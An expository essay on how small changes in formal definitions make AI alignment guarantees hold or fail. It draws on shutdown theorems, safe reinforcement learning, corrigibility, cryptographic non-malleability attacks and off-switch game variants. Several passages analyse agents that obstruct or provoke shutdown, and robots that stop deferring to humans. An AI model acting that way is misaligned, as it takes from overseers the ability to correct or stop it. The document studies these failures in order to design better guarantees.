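# How Small Changes in Formal Definitions Make or Break AI Alignment Guarantees

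## What a formal guarantee says and where its definitions can vary

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A formal alignment guarantee is a theorem that every AI system meeting certain conditions, in a certain mathematical model of the world, has a desirable property, such as keeping harm below a limit or shutting down whenever its operator requests it. Such guarantees are attractive because a theorem covers every situation in its model, while testing covers only a sample. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) illustrates the limits of testing with ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for several months and whose safety precautions users got around within a day of its release.

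Before anyone can prove anything about words like "harm" and "shut down", someone has to define them mathematically, and there is usually more than one reasonable way to do it. A definitional choice is any clause that someone could reasonably have written differently. Many of these choices don't affect whether a guarantee holds. Some are load-bearing, meaning that switching to a reasonable alternative makes a guarantee that held fail, or one that failed hold. Such a change is a flip, and a clause that looks like a technicality can cause one.

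### The three parts

A guarantee has three parts: a model of the world, conditions on the system, and the property proved. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) proves a theorem about shutdown that is short enough to examine part by part.

In this model, an AI system acts first, for example by holding a conversation as a chatbot. A human then requests shutdown or doesn't, and the system obeys or doesn't. The human ends up with some utility, a number for how good the outcome is, with zero as neutral. The system's policy is a rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. Expected utility is the average utility over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

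The theorem has three conditions. The system must be obedient, meaning that it shuts down when the human requests it. It must ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning that the human requests shutdown whenever letting the system continue has lower expected utility than stopping it. It must also be cautious, meaning that shutting it down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least zero. If all three hold, the policy is "beneficial", meaning that the human's expected utility is at least zero.

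The proof compares the policy with shutting down every time. Wherever continuing is worse than stopping, the vigilant human requests shutdown and the obedient system complies. Everywhere else, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The policy therefore does at least as well on average as always shutting down. Caution means that always shutting down has an average value of at least zero, so the policy does too.

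Without the caution condition, a system could make itself so indispensable that the human would lose 10 units of utility by stopping it and 5 by leaving it on. A vigilant human would leave it on because that is the smaller loss. The system never disobeys anyone, but the human's expected utility is −5. Carey and Everitt included caution as the third condition to rule out this case.

The guarantee is equally sensitive to how the property is defined. Suppose a system meets all three conditions and gives the human a gain of 3 half the time and a loss of 1 the other half, with no way to tell in advance which it will be. Its expected utility is 1, so it is beneficial. If the property were instead "utility never falls below zero", the same system would be a counterexample to the guarantee.

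Carey and Everitt's model has one variable for the system's decision to obey and another for whether it and any subagents it has built actually stop. A model that merged the two could not represent a system that obeys while its subagents keep running.

Dalrymple and colleagues similarly distinguish a world model, a safety specification (the formal statement of the property) and a verifier. The verifier produces the proof, so it is not part of what the theorem asserts. They state explicitly that the guarantee holds relative to the world model, and they want that model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, which is a demanding requirement.

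### One policy under two rules

Much of the work on safety limits comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. A reward function scores how desirable each action is in each situation, and the agent learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible. A cost function scores harm in the same way, and the designer sets a limit on cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write that limit. One of the most popular caps the expected total cost. A stricter one requires the total cost to stay under the cap with probability 1.

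A policy with a cost of 0 in 99% of runs and 100 in the other 1% has an expected cost of 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1. It meets the rule "expected cost at most 1" but breaks the rule "cost never above 1" by a factor of 100. It also meets an intermediate rule, "cost above 1 in at most 1% of runs", but would break that rule if the limit were tightened to 0.5%.

The strict rule implies the lenient one, because if a policy's cost never exceeds 1, its average cost can't exceed 1 either. The converse is false, as the policy above proves. Cryptographers call the first kind of result an implication, a proof that everything meeting one definition also meets another, and the second a separation, a proof that something meets one definition but violates another. *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1998) uses both to organise a family of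 definitions.

A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) suggests that even an agent with a sensible objective can end up with a policy like this. The agent can go left repeatedly before it goes right, and each move left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage. Under the rule "damage never above 5", the best policy goes left exactly five times. Under "expected damage at most 5", an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Both policies average 5 units of reward and 5 of damage, but the second goes left six or more times in (5/6)⁶, or about a third, of all episodes. Optimising under the second rule does not favour avoiding these episodes, because the rule limits only the average damage.

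The lenient rule is still in common use. The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that expected cost stays within a limit "with high probability", where the probability is over the randomness of the learning process. The phrase does not mean that harm is rare, and the paper notes that single runs may exceed the limit.

### The usual places of choice

Average against worst case is one place where definitions commonly diverge. The others recur often enough to list.

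- Order of quantifiers, that is, who or what comes first. A hash function turns long strings into short ones, so some two inputs must share an output (a "collision"). For any function fixed in advance, then, a short program exists that simply prints a collision, even if no human knows which program it is, as Rogaway explains in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (2007). Fix the program first and draw the function at random afterwards, and "no efficient program finds collisions" becomes a standard that a function family can hope to meet.
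- Who knows what. In the shutdown theorem, vigilance depends on the information the human has. Someone who leaves a harmful system running can still count as vigilant if none of the available evidence pointed to harm.
- Which outcomes count as failure. Albrecht, in *Definitions!*, offers students the definition "the attacker does not learn the key". A cipher that outputs every message unchanged satisfies it.
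- The comparison state. An impact measure is a penalty for how far an agent's actions change the world from some comparison state, its baseline. An agent that stands by while a house burns down has a large impact if the baseline is the world that morning, and none if the baseline is the world in which it did nothing.
- Average or worst case. The policy with the 1% chance of a cost of 100 passes on the first and fails on the second.
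- One round or many. Run that policy a hundred times and the chance of at least one cost of 100 is 63%. The same arithmetic applies to attacks: if one succeeds against a given user with probability ε, its chance of hitting at least one of n users is often about nε, as Koblitz and Menezes point out in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019). One in a million becomes one in a hundred across 10,000 users.

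Cryptographers have put a lot of effort into getting such clauses right. Their main tool is the security game, which defines security as a contest between an adversary and a system. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, explains that a definition has to specify what the adversary may do and when it has succeeded.

His first example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that should look random. The adversary receives the generator's output in game 1 and truly random strings in game 0, and outputs 1 or 0 to guess which game it is in. Its advantage is its chance of outputting 1 in game 1 minus its chance of outputting 1 in game 0. If a generator always produces 200 zeros, an adversary that outputs 1 when it sees 200 zeros has an advantage of 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is almost exactly 1. Against a good generator,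 every reasonable adversary has an advantage close to 0.

The rules of such a game are easy to get slightly wrong. Rogaway and Mihir Bellare once defined security for protocols that give two parties a shared secret key. In their game, the adversary is tested on whether it can tell the real key from a random one, and they required this test to be its last move. Charles Rackoff then found an example showing that the definition was too weak for some uses of the key. Letting the adversary continue after the test solved the problem.

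In Rogaway's view, some choices, such as whether to measure security by exact numbers or by how it scales as keys grow, leave the central idea of a definition intact. Each choice has to be checked individually to see whether it matters.

### Corrigibility

The alignment property with the most rival definitions is probably corrigibility: an agent's disposition to accept, and not to undermine, correction or shutdown by its overseers. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave four informal criteria:

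1. The agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least to notify the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems, so any agent it builds must be corrigible too.

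Although most people would agree with this list, "attempt", "manipulate" and "tends" are not mathematical terms. Carey and Everitt wrote in 2023 that no algorithm had yet satisfied all four criteria.

Soares and colleagues tried something more modest, a utility function for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent picks whichever action has the highest expected utility. If nobody presses the button, it receives the utility of its ordinary task. If somebody does, it receives a fixed payoff for shutting down and a lower one for refusing. Once the button is pressed, the exact size of the shutdown payoff doesn't matter, since any number above the payoff for refusing makes the agent prefer to shut down. But before then, the agent also compares that payoff with the utility of its ordinary task, so the size determines how it treats the button.

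Some invented numbers show how. The task is worth 10, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the button. The agent can obstruct them, which lowers the task's worth to 9 and the chance of a press to 10%. Or it can provoke them, which also lowers the task's worth to 9 but raises the chance to 90%. Its expected utilities are then:

| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Obstruct | Provoke |
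| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent obstructs a button press when the payoff for a press is 0, provokes one when it is 20, and leaves the button alone when it is 10. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that if an action sacrifices utility but makes a press less likely, some payoff is low enough to make that action attractive. If the action instead makes a press more likely, some payoff is high enough to do so. In this simple setting, matching the payoff to the most utility available without a press removes both incentives. They knew of no utility function that met all five of their formal requirements, which also cover successor agents.

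### Changed definitions and plain mistakes

A guarantee can stop being worth anything without any definition being at fault, so it pays to be strict about what went wrong.

When someone replaces the property, the original theorem remains true but does not show whether the new property holds. For example, a proof that expected cost stays below 1 remains valid even if a single run can have a cost of 100.

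A guarantee can also fail because an assumption is false. Security theorems usually take the form "if this mathematical problem is hard, then this scheme is secure". Koblitz and Menezes recount how David Jao and Vladimir Soukharev based a signature scheme in 2014 on the hardness of a modified version of a well-studied problem. Five years later, other researchers found that the modified version was easy. In such a case, the theorem can still be valid, but it doesn't show that the scheme is secure.

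A guarantee can also fail because its proof contains an error. OCB2 is an encryption method that its designer presented as provably secure and that entered an international standard in 2009. One of its building blocks is secure only under certain technical restrictions. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) showed that OCB2 does not always respect them, which opened it to practical attacks. The theorem was false as originally written, without any change to a definition. The original security proofs of GCM, another standard encryption method, also had a flaw, but the researchers who found it repaired the proofs, as they announced in NEC's *New Security Evaluation Results of GCM, an International Standard Authenticated Encryption Algorithm* (2012).

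Whether a proof is wrong can depend on a small choice in the definition. Koblitz and Menezes describe a method for checking a whole batch of digital signatures at once. Its security proof relied on an unstated assumption that all the messages in the batch were different, which the definition of security did not require. For one common setting, an attacker could include three copies of a message that nobody had signed, adjust one genuine signature to compensate, and pass the check. The proof therefore failed to establish the stated theorem, but it is valid if the definition requires the messages to be distinct. The mistake revealed that the guarantee depends on this condition, but only because someone checked which nearby statement the proof did support.

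### What different kinds of evidence can settle

The cases below rest on different kinds of evidence. Comparison proofs, many of them from cryptography, establish whether a system can meet one definition and fail another. Secrecy and non-malleability (the property that nobody can turn an encrypted message into an encryption of a related message) are a well-known pair compared this way. A single system that meets only one of the definitions is enough to prove that they differ, even if it is so contrived that nobody would build it.

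Altered game models are better at locating the cause. In the off-switch game, a small model of a robot that can let a human turn it off, researchers can change one assumption, hold the rest fixed and see whether the robot still defers. How useful the result is depends on how good the model is. Impossibility theorems concern whether any system can meet a definition, and their results depend heavily on the range of situations the definition covers.

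None of this mathematics shows whether a difference between definitions changes what a trained agent does. Controlled experiments can, but only for the environments tested. Deployed systems provide the harshest test, because attackers look for whatever a definition left out. But failures in deployment also mix bad definitions with bad engineering, and the two can be hard to separate afterwards. Analysing a proof line by line, or having a computer check it, can identify the clauses that the proof relies on, though a different proof of the same theorem might not need all of them.

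## Proofs from cryptography that similar definitions differ

Cryptographers have been writing definitions of secure encryption since the 1980s. They routinely check whether two definitions of the same idea are equivalent, and often find that they aren't. In the best-studied case, the difference comes from a clause about garbled messages that had seemed like a minor technicality.

### Secrecy does not prevent tampering

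In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt the resulting ciphertext.

Secrecy under chosen-plaintext attack is defined by a game between an adversary and a challenger, who runs the game. The adversary receives the public key and picks two messages of equal length. The challenger encrypts one of them at random, and the adversary has to guess which one from the resulting "challenge" ciphertext. The adversary's advantage is twice its chance of guessing correctly, minus 1, so guessing at random gives an advantage of 0 and always being right gives an advantage of 1. A scheme has secrecy if every efficient adversary has an advantage close to 0. "Chosen-plaintext" means that the adversary can encrypt any message it likes, as anyone with the public key can.

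ElGamal encryption has this property and is simple enough to work by hand. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number p, which means dividing each result by p and keeping the remainder. This example uses p = 23 and a base of 2.

1. The receiver picks a secret key, 6, and publishes 2⁶ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18.
2. To encrypt the message 3, the sender picks a random number, which here also happens to be 3, and computes 2³ = 8. The sender then computes 18³, which leaves 13, and multiplies the message by this mask: 3 × 13 = 39, which leaves 16. The ciphertext is (8, 16).
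3. The receiver raises 8 to the power of the secret key. The remainder is 13, the same mask. Dividing 16 by 13 modulo 23 gives back the message, 3.

The secrecy proof assumes that when p is hundreds of digits long, nobody without the secret key can efficiently tell the mask from a random one.

Suppose an attacker intercepts (8, 16) and doubles the second part. Dividing 32 by 23 leaves a remainder of 9, so the new ciphertext is (8, 9), which the receiver decrypts to 6 instead of 3. The attacker has doubled the message without learning what it was. A scheme that allows this kind of tampering is called malleable. In a sealed-bid auction, a malleable scheme would let a bidder offer exactly twice a rival's bid without being able to read it.

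Even ElGamal's secrecy theorem depends on which messages are allowed. It holds if they are squares modulo p and fails if they can be any number from 1 to p − 1. All the numbers above are squares modulo 23 (3 is the remainder of 7²). If the sender encrypts 5, which is not a square, the second part becomes 5 × 13 = 65, which leaves a remainder of 19. That isn't a square either, because the mask is always a square and a square times a non-square is a non-square. So an adversary that picks 3 and 5 as its two messages can guess correctly every time by checking whether the second part is a square. This check is fast even for large primes.

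A toy example in Dwork and Naor's *Non-Malleability* shows why secrecy alone isn't enough when the participants in a protocol may cheat. Alice and Bob want to flip a fair coin with the help of a judge. Alice encrypts a random bit with the judge's public key, then Bob does the same. The judge decrypts and announces both bits, and the result is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. If Bob can turn Alice's ciphertext into a different encryption of the same bit, he can make the result always 0, and if he can turn it into an encryption of the opposite bit, he can make it always 1. He can do both with the original encryption scheme of Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, even though it meets the definition of secrecy they introduced.

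### Defining non-malleability

Dolev, Dwork and Naor proposed the missing property, non-malleability, in *Non-Malleable Cryptography*. Their formal definition requires that for every adversary there is a simulator, an algorithm that never sees the ciphertext, that is just as good at producing encryptions of related messages.

In 1998, Bellare and colleagues replaced the simulator with a direct comparison. The adversary chooses a range of possible messages, receives an encryption of one drawn at random, and outputs some ciphertexts and a relation, such as "twice as large". Its advantage is the difference between how often the relation holds between its decrypted output and the real message, and how often it holds for a second random message that played no part in the encryption. The ElGamal example has 11 squares to choose from. The doubling attack satisfies "twice as large" every time for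 the real message and one time in 11 for the second message, so its advantage is 10/11.

Both definitions need a rule against trivial wins. An adversary could always satisfy the relation "equal" by copying the challenge ciphertext, so copying doesn't count as a win.

They also share a rule that the adversary loses if it outputs even one invalid ciphertext, meaning one that the receiver's decryption algorithm rejects. Bellare and colleagues justified this rule by explaining that the receiver will reject such a message anyway.

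### How an invalid vote can swing an election

*Construction of a Non-Malleable Encryption Scheme from Any Semantically Secure One* (Pass, shelat and Vaikuntanathan, 2006) describes an attack that this rule allows. Members of an association encrypt yes-or-no votes with a pollmaster's public key. The pollmaster decrypts the votes, discards any that are neither yes nor no, and announces whether the valid votes made a quorum and, if so, whether yes won.

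Bob wants the measure to fail. Suppose that he can turn Alice's encrypted vote into one that decrypts to no if she voted no, and is invalid if she voted yes. He never finds out how she voted, but the attack can serve him better than either voting no or deliberately spoiling his vote. To see this in numbers, let the quorum be five valid votes, let a tie count as a defeat, and suppose that Bob doesn't know how many other people will vote:

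| Other votes | Alice | Bob votes no | Bob spoils his vote | Bob uses the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 yes, 1 no | yes | passes | fails | fails |
| 2 yes, 1 no | no | fails | fails | fails |
| 3 yes, 1 no | yes | passes | passes | passes |
| 3 yes, 1 no | no | fails | passes | fails |

If the four cases are equally likely, the measure passes half the time whether Bob votes no or spoils his vote, but only a quarter of the time when he uses the attack. In the first row, an ordinary no vote backfires because it completes the quorum.

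Pass and colleagues showed that this attack works on DDN-Lite, a scheme that Dwork and Naor had each discussed informally as a simple way to get non-malleability for a single message. Its public key is a list of positions, each with two ordinary public keys, key 0 and key 1. To encrypt a message, the sender creates a fresh signing key and a matching verification key for a digital signature. The sender hashes the verification key to get one bit per position, which determines whether to use key 0 or key 1 there. The sender then encrypts the same message in every position and signs the whole bundle. The receiver checks the signature, decrypts every position, and rejects the bundle unless all the decrypted messages match.

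In an example with four positions, Alice's bits are 0110. Bob creates his own signature keys, which give him the bits 0011. He copies Alice's encrypted components in positions one and three, where their bits match, and encrypts "no" himself in positions two and four. Then he signs the bundle with his own key. If Alice voted no, all four positions contain "no" and the vote is valid. If she voted yes, two contain "yes" and two contain "no", so the pollmaster rejects it. The attack only requires that Bob's bits match Alice's in some positions and differ in others, which is almost certain with a realistic number of positions.

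Under the definition of Dolev, Dwork and Naor, this is not a break. Suppose Alice is equally likely to vote either way and the relation is "same vote as Alice". Bob succeeds when she votes no and fails when she votes yes, because her yes vote makes his ciphertext invalid. He therefore succeeds with probability 1/2. A simulator that ignores Alice's ciphertext and always votes no also succeeds with probability 1/2, so formally Bob has gained nothing.

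A similar attack works on auctions. If Bob knows that Alice's bid lies within a certain range and may submit enough bids, he can produce a set in which exactly one matches hers and the rest are invalid.

The stated reason for the rule, that the receiver rejects invalid ciphertexts, was true but incomplete. A rejection can have consequences, such as a missing quorum, and it can reveal information. Dwork and Naor point to an attack by Daniel Bleichenbacher on PKCS #1, a widely used encryption standard. By submitting altered ciphertexts and learning only whether each was valid, he could decrypt any message.

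But some changes to the treatment of invalid ciphertexts are harmless. In the Cramer–Shoup encryption scheme, an attacker who modifies a ciphertext almost always ends up with an invalid one, and knows that it is invalid. Canetti and Goldwasser changed a version of the scheme to return a random message for an invalid ciphertext instead of the word "invalid". Dwork and Naor report that this change does not weaken the scheme.

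### Removing the clause

Pass and colleagues' replacement game starts like the secrecy game. The adversary picks two messages of equal length and receives an encryption of one of them. It then outputs a list of ciphertexts. The challenger decrypts each one, but writes the failure symbol ⊥ for any that is invalid or copies the ciphertext the adversary received. The scheme is non-malleable if no efficient test can determine from the resulting list which message the challenger encrypted.

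An invalid ciphertext no longer ends the game. It counts as a possible result, and if it appears more often for one message than for the other, a test can use that difference. Against DDN-Lite, Bob picks the messages "no" and "yes". His output decrypts to "no" in one case and to ⊥ in the other, so the test is almost always right. For ElGamal, an adversary could pick 3 and 4 and double the challenge, which then decrypts to 6 or 8.

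The change also fixed a more serious problem. A scheme could meet the old definition for one ciphertext and still be malleable when the adversary received several. Rosario Gennaro and Yehuda Lindell had pointed out in 2003 that this was true of DDN-Lite. An auction or an election involves many ciphertexts, so non-malleability is of little use there unless it holds when the adversary sees several at once.

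The construction of DDN-Lite suggests how. Suppose that 20 people all cast the same vote, and Bob wants to cast it too. In each position, he needs a component encrypted with the key that his own bits select. Each of the 20 ciphertexts has an even chance of containing one, so the chance that none does is about one in a million. Even with 128 positions, he can nearly always assemble a complete bundle from copied components and sign it himself. This gives him a valid vote that matches theirs, whether they voted yes or no, so he breaks the scheme without submitting anything invalid.

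Cryptographers usually rule out such surprises with a hybrid argument, a proof that gets from one situation to another by small steps. For 20 votes it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some attack and some test can distinguish 20 encrypted no votes from 20 encrypted yes votes, with an advantage of η.
2. Line up 21 batches. The first contains only no votes, and each later batch has one more yes than the one before, until the last contains only yes votes.
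3. The differences between neighbouring batches have to add up to at least η, so the test must distinguish some neighbouring pair with an advantage of at least η/20.
4. Those two batches differ in only one vote. An adversary in the one-message game can guess which one it is, put its own challenge there, encrypt the other 19 votes itself, and run the attack on the whole batch.
5. It guesses the right place one time in 20. Pass and colleagues conclude that an advantage of η against ℓ messages yields at least η/ℓ² against a single message.

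If η is 0.8, the advantage against one message is at least 0.8/400 = 0.002. That is small, but much too large for a secure scheme. So a scheme that is secure for one message should be secure for many.

Running this argument on DDN-Lite shows where it fails under the old clause. If Bob chooses at random among the components he could copy, a batch with both yes and no votes almost certainly gives him a bundle with some of each, which is invalid. As the batches go from all no to all yes, his output is therefore "no" once, invalid 19 times, and "yes" once. A test can tell apart only two pairs of neighbouring batches, the first two and the last two, and in each pair one output is a valid vote and the other is invalid. The one-message attack that the argument produces is essentially the quorum attack.

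Under the old definition, Bob loses whenever his ciphertext is invalid, so this attack doesn't count and the argument proves nothing. The attack does count in the replacement game, and DDN-Lite already fails that game for one message. Pass and colleagues proved that any scheme secure in that game for one message is also secure for many, even when the messages are encrypted with different public keys.

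They also showed how to convert any public-key scheme with secrecy under chosen-plaintext attack into one that meets the new definition. Their construction adds a proof that every position contains the same message, and Bob can't supply this proof for components he copied. Checking the proof requires secret information. An attacker who can submit ciphertexts and see whether the receiver accepts them might gradually learn that information, so the theorem doesn't cover such attackers.

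### When the rival formulations agree

The quorum attack breaks DDN-Lite under the comparison definition, even with the rule that invalid ciphertexts lose. Bob's vote is valid and equal to Alice's with probability 1/2, and valid and equal to an unrelated random vote with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so his advantage is 1/4. This contradicts Pass and colleagues, who wrote in 2006 that DDN-Lite meets the comparison definition. Like Bellare and colleagues, they regarded the simulation and comparison definitions as equivalent, citing a proof by Mihir Bellare and Amit Sahai. If the two were equivalent, DDN-Lite would meet the comparison definition because it meets the simulation definition.

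A third formulation asks the adversary to guess which of two messages the challenger encrypted, after it has submitted one batch of ciphertexts and seen them decrypted. Here too the clause matters. If an invalid ciphertext counts as a wrong guess, Bob's attack is no better than tossing a coin:

| Definition, if invalid ciphertexts lose | Bob's success rate | What he has to beat | Is it a break? |
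| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | 1/2 | 1/2, by always voting no | No |
| Comparison | 1/2 | 1/4, for an unrelated vote | Yes |
| Guessing | 1/2 | 1/2, by tossing a coin | No |

Pass and colleagues noticed that Bellare and Sahai's paper was ambiguous on this point, because its formal guessing-style definition and the accompanying discussion treated invalid ciphertexts differently.

Watanabe (2023) showed that when the clause is present, the three formulations are equivalent under the strongest kind of attack. Under weaker kinds, a scheme can meet the simulation definition but fail the comparison definition, or meet the guessing definition but fail the simulation definition. Earlier proofs had established that all three are equivalent without the clause.

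Even that equivalence requires considering only schemes in which anyone can efficiently produce a ciphertext for every possible result of decryption, including ⊥, to avoid degenerate cases. *Relations Among Notions of Non-malleability for Encryption* (Pass, Shelat and Vaikuntanathan, 2007) fully characterised the simulation and indistinguishability approaches. According to Barbosa and Farshim's *Relations among Notions of Complete Non-Malleability*, the 2007 paper established that the simulation definition is strictly stronger than the comparison definition for encryption schemes in general. The restriction makes sense because a simulator has to match whatever the adversary does. It can't do so if the adversary can turn a ciphertext it has received into an invalid one but the simulator has no way to create an invalid ciphertext from scratch.

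So the clause about invalid ciphertexts determines whether the quorum attack counts under the simulation definition and whether three definitions that researchers had used interchangeably are equivalent.

### Two goals and three kinds of attack

In 1998, Bellare and colleagues compared definitions of secrecy and non-malleability under three kinds of attack. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the adversary has only the public key. In a "lunchtime" attack, it can also request decryptions of ciphertexts it chooses, but only before it receives the challenge ciphertext. In an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, it can continue making requests afterwards, for any ciphertext except the challenge. For every pair of the six resulting definitions, they proved either an implication or a separation.

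Secrecy and non-malleability are equivalent under adaptive attacks, because any useful way of tampering with an encrypted message is also a way of reading it. In ElGamal modulo 23, for example, an adversary that receives the ciphertext (8, 16) can double the second part, ask for the decryption of the result, (8, 9), and halve the answer to recover the original message.

Under the weaker attacks, non-malleability still implies secrecy, but the converse no longer holds. Non-malleability implies secrecy because an adversary that can tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains can also break non-malleability. It flips every bit of that message and encrypts the result, producing a ciphertext of a related message.

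This proof uses the adversary's ability to encrypt. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, but in private-key encryption, where the sender and receiver share one secret key, a definition has to grant the adversary this ability explicitly. Oded Goldreich pointed out that the implication fails without it. For example, a "scheme" could send the message in plain view, along with a tag that only someone with the secret key can compute. Nobody else could produce a different valid ciphertext, related to the original or not, but everybody could read the message.

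Bellare and colleagues also proved three separations:

- Secrecy under lunchtime attack does not imply non-malleability, even under chosen-plaintext attack.
- Non-malleability under chosen-plaintext attack does not imply secrecy under lunchtime attack.
- Non-malleability under lunchtime attack does not imply non-malleability under adaptive attack.

The proof that lunchtime secrecy does not imply non-malleability takes any scheme with lunchtime secrecy and modifies it to encrypt each message twice, once unchanged and once with every bit flipped. The message 1011 becomes an encryption of 1011 followed by an encryption of 0100. The receiver decrypts only the first part. The second part reveals nothing new to an adversary without access to decryption after the challenge, so the modified scheme still has lunchtime secrecy. But anyone can swap the two parts so that the receiver reads 0100, which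 makes the scheme malleable.

Secrecy under adaptive attack implies the other five definitions, and Bellare and colleagues recommended it as the standard. They admitted that the attack looks artificial when taken literally, since it is hard to see why an attacker who can have any other ciphertext decrypted couldn't have the target ciphertext decrypted too. They replied that protocols for agreeing on a temporary key effectively create this situation.

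### Four ways to forbid one question

Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz (2015), in *Subtleties in the Definition of IND-CCA*, found that researchers had written different versions of the rule that the adversary may not ask for the decryption of the challenge, and had assumed that the differences didn't matter. (IND-CCA is the technical name for secrecy under adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack.) The rule can apply throughout the attack or only after the challenge arrives. Separately, a definition can either count any run with a forbidden question as a loss for the adversary or exclude any adversary that might ask one.

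Forbidding questions about the challenge matters even before the challenge exists, because an adversary can accidentally ask one by submitting a ciphertext that later turns out to be the challenge. Suppose this has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. A penalty lowers the adversary's success rate by at most a billionth. Exclusion throughout the attack disqualifies the adversary however well it does otherwise, so a scheme that only such adversaries could break would count as secure.

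The three proved that the four versions are not all equivalent for public-key encryption. They also proved that all four are equivalent for key encapsulation, a close relative of public-key encryption that delivers a random key instead of a message the sender chooses.

In key encapsulation, the adversary doesn't choose any messages, so the challenger could generate the challenge before the attack begins, and nothing the adversary learned early on could influence it. In public-key encryption, the adversary can use what it learns from early decryptions to choose the two messages, and so affect which ciphertext it receives as the challenge. The wording of the rule therefore matters for public-key encryption but not for key encapsulation, although the two do nearly the same job, and anyone who tested the rule only on key encapsulation would have wrongly concluded that the wording was a matter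 of taste.

### Which systems fall between two definitions

Some separations rest on a scheme that nobody would use. One such scheme encrypts every message twice, the second time with its bits flipped, only to make tampering possible. It proves that lunchtime secrecy does not guarantee non-malleability, but it isn't evidence that any scheme in use has the first property and lacks the second. Likewise, a single contrived agent could prove that two definitions of corrigibility differ, but it would not show whether anybody is likely to train an agent that meets only one of them.

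Other separations involve schemes that people designed in good faith. ElGamal and the original Goldwasser–Micali scheme both provide secrecy but are malleable. DDN-Lite was designed to be non-malleable, and it meets the old definition of non-malleability but not its replacement.

Cramer–Shoup meets the strongest of the six definitions in the 1998 comparison but fails a stronger one, called "complete" non-malleability. Under this definition, as Barbosa and Farshim describe it, the adversary may also change the public key used for the related message. Marc Fischlin, who introduced the property, showed that neither Cramer–Shoup nor RSA-OAEP, another well-known scheme, achieves even its weakest form. Whether that is a problem depends on whether attackers can substitute their own keys in the protocol that uses the scheme.

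A scheme can also fail a definition for reasons that hardly matter. If a scheme keeps messages secret under adaptive attack, we can modify it by ending each ciphertext with an extra bit that the receiver ignores. An adversary can then flip this bit in the challenge ciphertext and ask for the decryption of the result, which is allowed because it differs from the challenge. The modified scheme fails the definition completely, although the extra bit tells an eavesdropper nothing about the message.

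Because of such cases, cryptographers proposed more lenient definitions that tolerate harmless changes to a ciphertext. Badertscher, Maurer and colleagues (2020) tested some of these against common uses of encryption, such as sending confidential messages over an insecure channel. One definition was too weak to ensure confidentiality. Two others were meant to relax secrecy under adaptive attack, but they aren't relaxations because that property does not imply them. Badertscher and colleagues then derived a new definition from each application.

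## The off-switch game with its assumptions changed one at a time

Soares and colleagues tried to make an agent indifferent to its shutdown button by choosing the right payoff. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead gives a robot the same goals as the human but makes it uncertain what they are, and proves that such a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Because the model is small, other researchers have been able to change its assumptions one at a time, and they found that the robot often stops deferring to the human.

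### The game and its theorem

The robot is considering one action, which would give the human utility U. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act without asking, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can wait, by telling the human what it wants to do. The human then lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

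The robot and the human receive the same payoff. In this game, a rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and switches the robot off otherwise. The theorem is that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the other two options. Waiting is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

If the robot waits, the payoff is U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is max(U, 0). This is always at least U, the payoff for acting, and at least 0, the payoff for switching off. Its average, E[max(U, 0)], is therefore at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Waiting does strictly better than acting when U is negative, and strictly better than switching off when U is positive.

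Suppose U is +10 or −8 with equal chance. Acting earns 1 on average and switching off earns 0. Waiting earns 10 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 5. This advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that U is +10, but a robot that is 99% sure still earns 9.9 by waiting, compared with 9.82 by acting.

Waiting and acting lead to different outcomes only when the human presses the switch. So waiting is better than acting exactly when the actions she would veto are harmful on average, however she decides what to veto. In several of the variants below, the theorem fails because this condition no longer holds.

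The simplest way to break the guarantee is to replace the human with chance. If lightning trips the switch half the time, regardless of U, waiting earns an average of 0.5 and acting earns 1, so the robot does better by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that the robot values the switch only because a press is evidence about U.

### A human who makes mistakes

Now let the human give the wrong answer with probability q. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − q and a bad one with probability q, so waiting earns 5(1 − q) − 4q = 5 − 9q. Acting still earns 1. The robot stops deferring once q is above 4/9, or about 44%. Just above that threshold the human is still right more often than wrong, but vetoing a good action forfeits 10, while vetoing a bad one avoids a loss of only 8.

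Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered this case, and thought that losing deference is not always a failure. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They modelled a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and found that the less sure the robot is about U, the more human error it can tolerate and still defer. A robot that is certain that U is +10 earns 10 by acting and 10(1 − q) by waiting, so any chance of human error makes it act.

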